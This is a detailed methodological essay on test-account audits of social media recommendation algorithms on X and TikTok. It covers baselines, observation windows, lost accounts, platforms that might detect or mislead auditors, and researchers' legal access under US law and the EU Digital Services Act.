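Morosini and colleagues estimate this total effect, which includes both X's direct response to the age and everything that follows through the feedback loop. Reaction rates were almost identical in the four groups, between 62.5 and 63.7 per cent, but the accounts could still have reacted to different posts.

The total effect is the right quantity for someone who wants to know what an older user with these habits would see. An auditor who wants only the direct response would have to keep the accounts' actions the same as well as their policy, as the counterfactual bots did during their first 60 videos. The auditor could also compare feeds before the accounts have reacted to anything, but that gives far less data.

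The choice of outcome may also hide an effect. The researchers set the signals before the accounts followed users X suggested, so a change of age or state could have altered those suggestions. If a Texas address raised the share of right-leaning content by 5 points in both feeds, the lift would not change, and the auditor would report no effect.

The language model's own biases raise a separate problem. Morosini and colleagues say that any additive bias cancels when they compare accounts with the same persona. If real people would see 10 per cent political posts with one age and 12 per cent with another, a bias that added the same amount to both figures would leave the difference at 2 percentage points.

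| | Younger age | Older age | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Model's habits add 3 points | 13% | 15% | 2 points |
| Model's habits double the share | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

The bias cancels only in the second row. Something like the third row is quite likely because of a feedback loop, in which a model that reacts too readily to political posts gets more chances to do so in the feed that already contains more of them. The difference would still be a real effect on accounts run by GPT-4o, but it would overstate the effect on people. Running some of the accounts with a second model, or with a prompt that makes the model react less readily, would show how much the estimate depends on the model.

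A change of location can also affect what X shows in two ways. X may use an address in Ohio to guess something about the user, or it may show local news and sports to everyone who connects from Ohio. Only the first is a response to who the user seems to be, and the audit can't tell them apart. One persona provides an accidental check, because its original and new states were both California. X should have received the same kind of address from both groups, so a difference between them would indicate how far noise, or something else about the accounts, can look like an effect of location.

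Age and gender raise the opposite problem, since X may have ignored these cues. X had each account's declared birth date but could only guess its gender from the display name, and the researchers could not verify that it did. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome when all personas were pooled, either because X treated apparent men and women alike on average or because it never inferred their gender. Where a platform lets users download the data it holds on them, an auditor could look there for an inferred gender, just as Mosnar and colleagues looked for likes and follows in data downloaded from TikTok.

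Recommendation code that X released in January 2026 suggests that cues such as a birth date may now matter little. PPC Land reports that the code ranks posts by predicted engagement, using a model that analyses the user's past likes, replies and shares, with no hand-engineered features. A birth date might then affect the feed only indirectly, for instance through the accounts that X suggests to a new user. But the audit took place more than a year before the release, and outsiders can't confirm how the live system works without the trained model and X's production data.

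### Choosing a baseline

The amplification ratio in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) comes from Twitter's own experiment, which had kept a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological feed since 2016. The researchers compared this group with users on the personalised feed, measuring the share of each who saw at least one tweet from a given set. In Britain, the ratio was +112 per cent for Labour politicians and +176 per cent for Conservatives.

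Those figures are not comparable with those from the 2024 audit, because they count people reached instead of posts in a feed. They also depend on whether amplification is calculated for a party or a single politician. Suppose two politicians from the same party reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed, and each reaches 150 in the ranked feed, an amplification of 50 per cent. If the ranked feed shows both to the same 150 people, the party's amplification is also 50 per cent, but if it shows them to separate audiences, the party reaches 300 people and its amplification is 200 per cent. This is how Huszár and colleagues could find a difference between parties but no significant link between individual politicians' amplification and their party.

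The algorithm influenced even the random control group, because people with the chronological feed still saw tweets that others had shared after finding them in the ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the groups more alike, so the true effects were probably larger than those measured.

X's current design creates a bigger difficulty. The Following feed contains posts from accounts the user follows, whereas the For You feed also includes posts from strangers. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published code for the For You feed, takes these from a global pool. If 10 per cent of posts from followed accounts and 20 per cent of posts in the global pool are political, a feed drawn at random in equal parts from both would be 15 per cent political. An auditor comparing this with the Following feed would report amplification of 50 per cent, even though no algorithm had ranked political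 posts above others. Morosini and colleagues say that their ratio captures the whole change in exposure from switching feeds. The whole change is what matters to someone choosing between feeds, but the ratio doesn't show how much of it comes from ranking.

An auditor could get closer to the effect of ranking by comparing only posts from followed accounts in the For You and chronological feeds, but this would leave out much of what X recommends. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports that, for test accounts that followed others, 56 to 62 per cent of the posts in their For You feeds came from accounts they did not follow. These posts have no chronological baseline.

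Their solution was to use other accounts. They ran 120 in autumn 2024, in four groups of 30. One group followed left-leaning media and politicians, one followed right-leaning ones, one followed a balanced mixture and one followed nobody. None of the accounts liked or clicked on anything, so that the feedback loop would not affect the comparison. For each author, the researchers counted appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight for posts near the top, and calculated

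amplification = (E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1

where E_left is the average for the left-leaning accounts and E_balanced is the average for the balanced ones. An author with a score of 9 in left-leaning feeds and 4 in balanced ones has an amplification of 10/5 − 1, or 100 per cent.

Compared with the balanced accounts, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more posts from authors on their own side and fewer from authors on the other. This baseline is good at detecting differences in how X treats the two sides, but it can't detect anything X does for everyone. If an author appeared 20 times per 1,000 posts in every feed, the measured amplification would be zero, however strongly X was promoting that author. The accounts that followed nobody help to detect such effects. Ye and colleagues found that these accounts' feeds leaned right, but that doesn't show whether X favoured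 right-leaning posts or whether such posts were more common or more popular at the time.

A chronological feed has a similar limitation as a baseline, because the platform influences whom people follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that users tend to follow accounts they have seen in the ranked feed, and that people may learn to post what the algorithm promotes. Both change what appears in the chronological feed. In the 2024 audit, every test account followed only accounts that X had suggested. The Following feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although eight of the 14 personas leaned left. If X's suggestions contributed to this imbalance, the baseline already included some of the bias the auditors were trying to measure.

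An audit can also lose its baseline when the platform changes the feed used for comparison. NDTV reports that X now ranks the Following feed with its AI system, Grok, although Elon Musk said users could still choose chronological order. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the change to November 2025, and its writer could not find the chronological option on an Android phone the following February. An auditor who repeats the 2024 comparison without first switching the Following feed to chronological order will be comparing two ranked feeds.

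## How the observation window shapes a finding and how soon it expires

The observation window is the period during which an auditor records what a platform shows an account. Its length matters because a new account's feed may take days to reflect the account's behaviour. The platform's content and ranking algorithm also change, so a finding that was accurate on the dates of the audit can go out of date without anyone noticing.

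### Learning, levelling off and fading

Take a test account that watches political videos. On its first day, 10 per cent of its feed is political. The share rises by 2.5 points a day until it reaches 25 per cent on day 7, and then stays there. An auditor who stops after three days will report an average of 12.5 per cent. One who continues for 14 days will report about 21 per cent, although the account spent the whole second week at 25. For a window of T days, where T is at least 7, the average is

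25 − 52.5/T

because the days before the plateau fall short of 25 per cent by a total of 52.5 points. Even a 30-day audit would report only about 23 per cent.

An auditor can get the long-run figure by discarding the first six days, which takes much less work than running a longer audit. But an auditor who wants to know what new users see in their first week should keep those days and report 17.5 per cent. The auditor should choose between these two estimands before looking at the data, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the window with the most striking result.

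A short window can also create a difference between groups. If a platform takes two days to detect an interest in football and six to detect one in politics, the platform will appear to favour football in a three-day audit, even if both subjects end up with the same share of the feed.

Personalisation in real feeds can fluctuate within days. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* followed most of its accounts for 15 days in September 2025, for about an hour a day. For accounts trained only on American politics, videos that matched their interests soon made up 60 to 80 per cent of the feed. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share dropped to about 20 per cent, roughly where it had started, and then recovered. The researchers interpret these dips as exploration, in which the recommender tries out other subjects. An auditor who looked only at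 the end of day 3 might have concluded that TikTok was no longer tailoring the feed to that interest.

At first, accounts trained on flat-earth videos received more and more of them. After five days, cooking videos, which these accounts also watched and liked, began to dominate. A four-day audit would have recorded the increase in flat-earth videos but missed the reversal.

An interest can also fade once the account stops acting on it, as it did when YouTube accounts switched from far-right to centrist videos. To study this on TikTok's mobile app, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a way to clone accounts. Their software sends TikTok the same viewing record from several new accounts, which gives them all the same history. The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each:

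1. After some initial training, an account watched every video about one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest.
2. Four clones of that account then showed that they had lost interest. Two skipped videos about the topic, and two watched them and marked them "Not interested".
3. One clone of each kind carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

The team ran this five times for each topic. Both ways of showing disinterest reduced the number of videos about the topic, and "Not interested" usually worked better. But when accounts went back to watching the topic, it often dominated their feeds again, especially if it was cooking or fitness. An auditor who stopped after the second phase would have missed this.

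Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, because the accounts had also given it new evidence by watching the topic again. To test whether the old interest had an effect, an auditor would need to compare these accounts with ones that started watching the topic for the first time on the same day. The new accounts in this experiment skipped everything, so they don't provide that comparison.

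### Separating changes in the account, the content and the algorithm

A feed may look different a month later because the account has a longer history, because people are posting different things, or because the company has altered its algorithm. If all the accounts in an audit start on the same date, the auditor can't separate the first explanation from the other two, because every account reaches its sixth day on the same calendar date. In the September 2025 audit of TikTok, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts received bursts of political videos at the same times. If the accounts all started together, the bursts could reflect events in the news or a stage that every account reaches at that age.

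Staggered starts solve this problem. Suppose an auditor starts a new group of identical accounts each week and records the share of political videos in their feeds:

| Accounts started in | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Week 2 | not running | 15% | 25% |
| Week 3 | not running | not running | 20% |

The share rose from 10 to 25 per cent for the first group, but it also rose from 10 to 15 to 20 per cent for brand-new accounts, so 10 of the 15 points came from changes on the platform. An auditor with only the first group might attribute the whole rise to TikTok learning about the accounts. Comparing accounts of different ages in the same week gives the effect of an account's history, which is 5 points after one week and still 5 after two.

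This calculation assumes the groups differ only in when they started. If the accounts that started in week 2 trained on more interesting videos, the auditor would mistake that difference for a change on the platform.

A cheaper design uses fresh accounts at each wave and retires the old ones. Every account is the same age when the auditor measures it, so a longer history cannot explain a change between waves, but the auditor learns nothing about older accounts. Untrained accounts in each wave provide a baseline. If political content rises by 8 points for both trained and untrained accounts, the platform is showing more politics in general, and its response to the training may not have changed.

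Cloning a test account can isolate the effect of its history within a single day. Kaplan and colleagues compared a new account with a clone of one that had already skipped 200 videos. Both accounts then ran at the same time and skipped every video, so any difference between them had to come from the earlier viewing or from noise.

None of these designs separates a change in content from a change in the algorithm. To do that, an auditor needs a fixed set of items, such as the 65 videos that Yan and Wu had all their accounts open. If an auditor opened the same videos a year later from newly trained accounts and the comments appeared in a different order, new videos could not be the reason, though the order might still have changed because the comments had gained likes and replies. An auditor has even less control in a feed, because the platform can always choose from newer videos.

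Items can also disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes test accounts that collected TikTok videos between July and November 2024 and Instagram posts in early 2025. When the researchers looked for them through the platforms' official data services between March and June 2025, some were unavailable because of deletions, moderation or changes to account visibility. Auditors who want to compare content over time therefore have to save it when they first see it.

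### Repeating the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues tested how well findings about TikTok last by repeating two earlier audits, by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues. They also used a measure from a third audit, by Mousavi and colleagues. Mosnar and colleagues collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman did.

The replication took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code was incomplete, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code did not work. TikTok's web pages had also changed, and changed several more times during the project. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary from the team's research institute in Bratislava, gives the example of a program that looks for a button labelled "Allow All" and stops working when TikTok changes the label to "Accept".

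Some changes affected the experiment itself. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, far more than before. Boeker and Urman's accounts had simulated interest in a sports event held that year, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend years later, so Mosnar and colleagues used general subjects such as food, pets and video games instead.

Each scenario compared a control account with one that did something different, such as liking certain videos. Both watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Some of the earlier findings held and others did not:

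| | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
| Effect of location | Significant | Strong |
| Videos that matched the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Most influential action | Following a creator | Watching |
| Watching for longer than 75% of a video | Little further effect | Strong effect at four times through |

Because of this drop in similarity, reusing an old noise baseline can mislead an auditor. If an auditor in 2025 found that a treated account's feed was 10 per cent similar to a control's, comparing this with the earlier figure of 35 per cent would suggest that the treatment had a large effect, even though two identical accounts would have differed just as much.

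The change in which action was most influential is weaker evidence that TikTok had changed, because likes and follows were missing from TikTok's records and some of the earlier scripts had flaws. Most scenarios also had only one account on each side, although the researchers repeated a few and got similar results.

The measured effect of location also depended on how similarity was defined, so two auditors could report very different effects from the same feeds. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar to each other as American accounts were. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, similarity was about 65 per cent for accounts in different countries and 80 to 90 per cent for American accounts.

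Mosnar and colleagues conclude that findings from one-off audits often hold only in the short term. They compared two periods years apart, so their data can't show exactly how long a finding lasts. The similarity between feeds might have fallen gradually or changed in a single week in 2023. Other findings may expire much sooner. Aarne failed to reproduce the *Wall Street Journal*'s depression experiment only four months after it appeared, though that attempt was a single run under different conditions.

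### Two audits of the 2024 election

Two of the largest recent audits took place around the American presidential election of November 2024. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts every week for 27 weeks, using 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. They trained most accounts for a day on up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then played whatever TikTok recommended for six days. A few of the Georgia accounts had no training. The team reset every phone at the end of each week.

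Ye and colleagues instead kept the same passive accounts running throughout and collected their feeds four times a day.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | TikTok | X |
| Window | 30 April to 11 November 2024 | 2 October to 19 November 2024 |
| Accounts | 567 attempted, 323 used | 120 |
| Life of each account | One week | About six weeks |
| Recommendations collected | 284,093 videos | 9.79 million posts |

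On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5 percentage points more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 points more from the opposing side. Most of that content attacked Democrats. Such attacks made up 14.2 per cent of what Democratic accounts saw, whereas attacks on Republicans made up 5.8 per cent of what Republican accounts saw. Like, comment and follower counts did not explain the difference.

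On X, partisan accounts saw more from their own side. Among the 20 authors that X recommended most to accounts following nobody, right-leaning authors had about 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13 per cent.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that both Democratic and Republican accounts received more content from their own side as the election approached. Since every account was only a week old, a longer account history can't explain the trend. They suggest it may reflect users becoming more partisan, or the debate in Congress over banning TikTok, but they cannot tell whether the algorithm changed.

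Their training may have changed slightly, however. The published paper states that the channels used for training stayed the same throughout, but the team's account, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, mentions that two Republican channels disappeared partway through and had to be replaced. Replacing two channels is unlikely to explain a trend that appeared for both parties, though it might have affected the comparison between them. The same account reports that the phones assigned to Texas lost their connection in late July and August, so the Texas figures cover only 18 of the 27 weeks.

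Each account lasted only a week, which also limits what the study can show about ordinary users. Political content rose sharply after the training day, then declined as the accounts kept watching, but stayed well above the level for untrained accounts. The six-day average is therefore probably higher than the share an older account would see if it behaved the same way.

In the audit of X, the accounts got older as the election approached. If their feeds became more political in October, either their longer history or the campaign could have been the cause. Combining the two designs, by starting new accounts every week and keeping some of the old ones running, would have separated these explanations.

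### What an election period allows one to generalise

During a campaign, candidates and their supporters post more, users pay more attention to politics, and the platform has more political content to recommend. Accounts that run at the same time all face these conditions, so comparing them can still fairly estimate the effect of their training during those weeks. But the effect may be smaller or reversed at other times. Ye and colleagues warn that their results may not be reproducible in a less politically sensitive period.

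Data from after the election would help, but neither audit has much. The audit of X continued for two weeks after polling day, when the result still dominated the news. In an earlier version of their study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues say they had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025. They had to stop on 11 November because TikTok had improved its detection of automated accounts.

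Evidence from other periods suggests that the campaign was not the only cause of the right-leaning result on X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* analysed the feeds of real Twitter users in February 2023, more than a year and a half before the election. Right-leaning authors gained more visibility than others when users switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, whatever the users' politics. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how authors posted, whether they were verified and how much attention Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gave them. In a politically balanced sample of 376 users, Musk appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. A right-leaning skew might therefore persist for years without any rule that favours conservatives, and might weaken if authors changed how they posted or Musk paid attention to different people.

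Later evidence from TikTok points the other way. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* found no advantage for either side in September 2025. In January 2026, accounts trained on both sides showed a tilt towards left-leaning videos, which grew slightly over nine days. The researchers caution that an audit would need to run for months to find a long-term trend.

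The two audits may have produced different results because TikTok changed its algorithm, but differences in method or politics could also explain them. The 2024 accounts watched whatever came up on a phone, whereas the later ones used the website and liked and bookmarked only videos that matched their interests. The president was also a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in January 2026. If people on TikTok mostly attack whoever is in power, and the algorithm promotes popular attacks, the same algorithm would have promoted anti-Democratic videos in 2024 and anti-Republican ones in January 2026. Neither study tested this explanation.

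The finding most likely to hold outside an election is that a feed responds to an account's political behaviour, because this response appears in 2024 and 2025, on both platforms and with several kinds of account. The size of the response and which party benefits are much less certain.

### Repeating an audit over time

KInIT proposes continuous audits that apply the same method to several platforms. In most newer studies so far, researchers ask new questions instead of repeating old ones. KInIT's later audit of contested topics on TikTok, for example, can't show whether the early 2025 findings about watching and following still hold, because its accounts had different interests and behaved differently. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to a continuous audit by repeating the same procedure every week for half a year.

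Detecting a change between waves takes more accounts than detecting an effect within one. Suppose training raises the share of political videos by 10 points in the first wave and by 3 points in the second, with a standard error of 4 points in each. The change is 7 points, and its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, so chance could easily explain it. The auditor therefore can't conclude that the effect has disappeared, even though it is statistically significant only in the first wave. To detect a change in an effect as reliably as an effect of the same size, an auditor needs twice as many accounts in each wave.

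## When platforms recognise, block or restrict test accounts

Most audit methods assume that a platform treats a test account like any other user's. Lécuyer and colleagues state this assumption openly. They designed XRay for an "honest-but-curious" service, which exploits personal data for profit but does not try to obstruct the audit by finding and disabling test accounts. If the assumption is false, auditors may lose accounts or record outputs that ordinary users never see.

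### Spam defences and deliberate special treatment

Platforms restrict automated accounts for reasons unrelated to audits. YouTube limits how fast an account can view videos so that spammers cannot inflate view counts, and many services limit requests from a single network address. Test accounts trigger these defences because they resemble spam accounts.

Platforms' defences also affect how auditors work. Haroon and colleagues, for example, relied on cookies instead of logged-in accounts because of phone verification. Chandio and colleagues warn that a website may also serve different content to suspected bots (*How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, 2023, an earlier version of their YouTube study).

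A platform could identify likely auditors and deliberately show them a more acceptable feed. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running.

The platform's motive makes no difference to the measurement. Suppose a platform shows 10 points more political content to accounts that declare a younger age, but gives a generic feed to any account it suspects of being automated. If it suspects half the accounts in each group, the auditor will measure an effect of 5 points. If it suspects all of them, the measured effect will be zero. The auditor could detect a wholly generic feed by checking whether training has changed the accounts' recommendations, but this check would miss a feed that is still personalised and differs from an unsuspected account's feed only in the respect under study.

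There is little public evidence that platforms single out auditors in this way. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collaboration between Meta and independent scientists on political polarisation, which drew criticism because Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. That project studied real users rather than test accounts, and the change in the algorithm does not prove that Meta intended to mislead.

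### How lost accounts bias a comparison

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but later suspensions can make them differ. Suppose an auditor runs 100 treated accounts through internet addresses in another state and 100 controls through local ones, and the address has no effect on the feed. Half the accounts in each group browse heavily and see 30 per cent political content. The other half browse lightly and see 10 per cent. The platform's spam filter then suspends 30 of the heavy-browsing treated accounts because it treats heavy browsing from those addresses as suspicious.

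| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and light browsers at the start | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Average political content at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Heavy and light browsers after suspensions | 20 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Average political content after suspensions | 15.7% | 20% |

The auditor would report that the address reduces political content by 4.3 points. The comparison can be biased even if both groups lose the same number of accounts. If the platform had also suspended 30 light browsers from the control group, each group would have 70 accounts left, but the control average would rise to 24.3 per cent and the false effect would double to 8.6 points.

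An auditor can avoid this bias by comparing all the accounts over the days before the first suspension, though this shortens the observation window. The auditor can also calculate a range for the effect. The 30 missing accounts could have seen anything from 0 to 100 per cent political content, so the average for the full treated group lies between 11 and 41 per cent, and the effect between −9 and +21 points. This range includes the true value of zero but is too wide to be much use. Replacing the lost accounts creates a new problem, because the replacements start later and have shorter histories.

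Verification can cause similar problems before an audit begins. If phone numbers cost more in one country, the auditor may afford fewer accounts there, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The estimate is biased if the accounts that pass verification would see different content from those that fail.

The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues lost accounts both at sign-up and after they went live. Live accounts stayed active for an average of 12.8 to 13.4 days, depending on the group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The failures at sign-up are more concerning. They were most common in the location group, and a chi-squared test on the numbers that went live in the four groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is some, but not strong, evidence that the failures were related to the treatment.

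Morosini and colleagues treat the accounts in a group as interchangeable, but the accounts had different names, birth dates and network addresses. Any of these differences could have affected whether X verified an account and what it showed that account.

### The bouncer problem

A platform can also treat auditors like everyone else but lie about its reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a platform to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The customers are wearing white shoes and were refused entry, so the explanation seems to hold.

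In their model, a system makes a yes-or-no decision y about a person with legitimate attributes x_l and forbidden attributes x_d. To hide its use of x_d, the system invents a second rule, C′, that uses only the legitimate attributes and happens to give the same decision for this person:

C′(x_l) = y

It then explains C′ instead of the real rule. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a rule always exists, so a single explanation can never expose the lie. Half of all possible legitimate rules would work, since half of them admit this person and half refuse.

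If a bouncer turns a customer away for wearing white shoes but admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two people with the same legitimate attributes who receive different decisions. They prove that a system that uses forbidden attributes always has at least one such pair, but finding it could mean trying every possible input.

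To see how hard the search might be, they trained neural networks to rate credit risk using data on 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped sensitive attributes between customers. The rating changed in 4.25 per cent of cases when they swapped employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together, and in 0.27 per cent when they swapped only sex and marital status. They estimate that an auditor would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident of finding an incoherent pair. A simple calculation from the average rates gives lower figures, about 106 and 1,700. Limits on how many queries a user can send would make the search harder.

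A test-account audit compares accounts that differ in one attribute and looks for contradictory decisions. A contradiction is proof only if the system gives each person one fixed decision. A recommender can show a video to one account and not to its twin by chance, and recommending one video does not rule out recommending another, so a single mismatched pair proves nothing. The method also depends on seeing the decisions the platform makes for real users. If the platform recognises the test accounts and treats them all the same, the audit will never find a contradictory pair.

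### Changing the system after the audit

A company could answer every question truthfully and then change its system once the auditor has left. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask how an audit's result could survive this. They assume that the company must keep the answers it has already given, since the auditor could ask again, but can change its answers about everyone else. They also assume that the auditor knows the population and the type of model in use. The property they measure is demographic parity, the difference in acceptance rates between two groups:

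μ = P(accepted | group 1) − P(accepted | group 0)

Suppose a lender refuses everyone in group 0, and group 1 has 200 people. The auditor tests 100 of those 200 at random and finds that the lender accepts 40, so the estimate of μ is 40 points. That estimate may be accurate on the day of the audit, but the lender can then refuse all 100 untested people, which reduces μ to 20 points, or accept them all, which raises it to 70.

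Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen margin ε for every model h that the company could switch to:

|μ(h) − estimate| ≤ ε

An auditor can need very few questions if the model is simple. If the auditor knows that a lender accepts everyone above some income cut-off, ten questions are enough to find the cut-off among 1,000 income levels, because each answer halves the range. The lender then cannot change its treatment of anyone without contradicting an earlier answer. Yan and Zhang found a method that needs the fewest possible questions in the worst case, but the computation is impractical for large models, so they also designed a faster method that performs nearly as well.

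In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show why this offers little help with most modern systems. If a model is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, an auditor can't infer its answer about one person from its answer about another. They prove that no way of choosing questions can then do better than random sampling. In experiments with common types of model, they also found that more flexible models were harder to audit robustly. They argue that regulators should have more than black-box access.

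Both papers assume that the same question always gets the same answer. An auditor of a social media feed cannot assume even that, because the posts vary over time and by chance whether or not the platform has changed anything.

### Checking answers against outside knowledge

A platform that recognises every audit query can answer those queries with a substitute model that ordinary users don't get. The auditor's records will then look exactly like those from a platform that uses the substitute model for everyone, so no black-box test based on those records alone can tell the two platforms apart. If the platform recognises only some of the queries, the rest will still show its real behaviour, but the audit will underestimate the effect.

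Outside knowledge can help auditors. In the 2025 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. They assume the worst case, in which the platform recognises every query and sees them all before answering. They also assume that an honest platform's errors on the auditor's cases would stay below a threshold.

Suppose an auditor knows which of 200 borrowers repaid their loans. In group A, 60 out of 100 did, and in group B, 40 out of 100 did. A lender's model approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. In each group, it approves four people who did not repay and refuses four who did, so it is wrong about 16 people, or 8 per cent. To appear to approve both groups equally, the lender tells the auditor that it would approve 20 more people from group B. If it picks them at random from those it refused, nearly all will be people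 who did not repay, and its errors will rise to about 33, or 17 per cent. An auditor who tolerates an error rate of no more than 12 per cent would notice.

If the lender knew the auditor's records, it could approve everyone who repaid plus 20 others from group B. It would then make only 20 errors, or 10 per cent, and pass. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects and some fair model would meet those expectations.

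Keeping the records private does not always work. If the two groups had repaid at the same rate, a lender that discriminated against group B could give the auditor more accurate answers than its customers get. According to the paper's formula, the chance of detecting an altered model falls to zero when the correct answers are fair by the auditor's measure. The approach also requires that correct answers exist. An auditor might know that a post breaks no rules and should stay up, but there is no correct answer to which video an app should recommend next.

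Another solution is to compare what a platform tells auditors with what it shows the public. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, for a platform that gives auditors a special interface and could answer differently there. The two sources need not match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the platform were honest and does not rely on the platform for that figure.

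In a simulation using income data, the platform changed about a third of women's negative results to positive, but only in its answers to auditors. The method detected this 70 per cent of the time by checking 127 of 750 queries. It assumes that the platform does not single out the auditor on its public interface, which is in doubt if the auditor views that interface through test accounts.

### Terms of service and American law

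Large platforms' terms of service commonly forbid false profiles and automated data collection. A platform can close the accounts of researchers who break those terms, and may be able to sue them for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking.

*Sandvig v. Barr* reduced that fear. Academics challenged the Act in court because they planned to test recruitment websites for racial and gender discrimination by giving them false information. In March 2020, a federal district court in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service in this way was not a crime under the Act. It therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected the research.

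Morosini and colleagues date the decision to 2018 and write that it allowed researchers to violate terms of service for research. This overstates the ruling, which concerned criminal liability and so does not prevent a platform from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract. It also came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, but left open whether contracts and policies can help to define unauthorised access.

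### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines, but neither gives them a right to run test accounts. A service counts as very large if about 10 per cent or more of the EU's population use it each month. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator can require a company to give vetted researchers data that is not public. This route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Under Article 40(12), companies must give qualifying researchers data that is already public on their services. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections.

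In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, the Commission cited burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including inadequate data access for researchers. Its objections included X's terms, which prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

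In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X's owner is trying to have the fine overturned, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will join the challenge. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

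Test accounts can reveal large gaps between what users see and the data that platforms provide to researchers. When *Platforms' Research API Data Access* looked up the posts that its test accounts had collected, up to about half of the public content was missing from the companies' research services. For a single Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 pieces of information, while Meta's research service provided 100. This does not prove that the companies were hiding anything, because posts disappear over time and the Act does not clearly define public data.

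Getting access can also be slow and uncertain. The same paper describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that ask to see drafts before publication. In *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), researchers complain that they can apply only for temporary access tied to one project, which makes longer studies difficult.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) reports that auditors who apply for access to a platform's data service often have to disclose what they intend to study, which may compromise the result. The company could use this information to change its system before the audit begins.

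## What a measured effect leaves undetermined

In May 2014, the AdFisher experiment found that browsers set to male saw advertisements for a "$200k+" executive coaching service far more often than browsers set to female. Random assignment makes it very likely that the gender setting caused the difference. But the experiment cannot show who produced the difference or whether it affects real women looking for work, and someone who wants to end it needs to know both.

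### Who produced the gender difference

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, set out the possible sources of the AdFisher result:

| Source | How it could send the advertisement mostly to men |
|---|---|
| The advertiser | Asked Google to reach men, or chose interests or keywords more common among men |
| Google | Set its system to show the advertisement to men more often |
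| Other advertisers | Bid more to reach women, and so outbid the coaching service |
| Other users | Clicked in patterns from which Google's system learned that men were likelier to respond |

Several of these could have acted together. Google always plays some part, because its system determines what effect the other inputs have.

The coaching service, the Barrett Group, denied targeting by gender and said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. Google suggested that other advertisers might have paid more to reach women, and both statements could be true.

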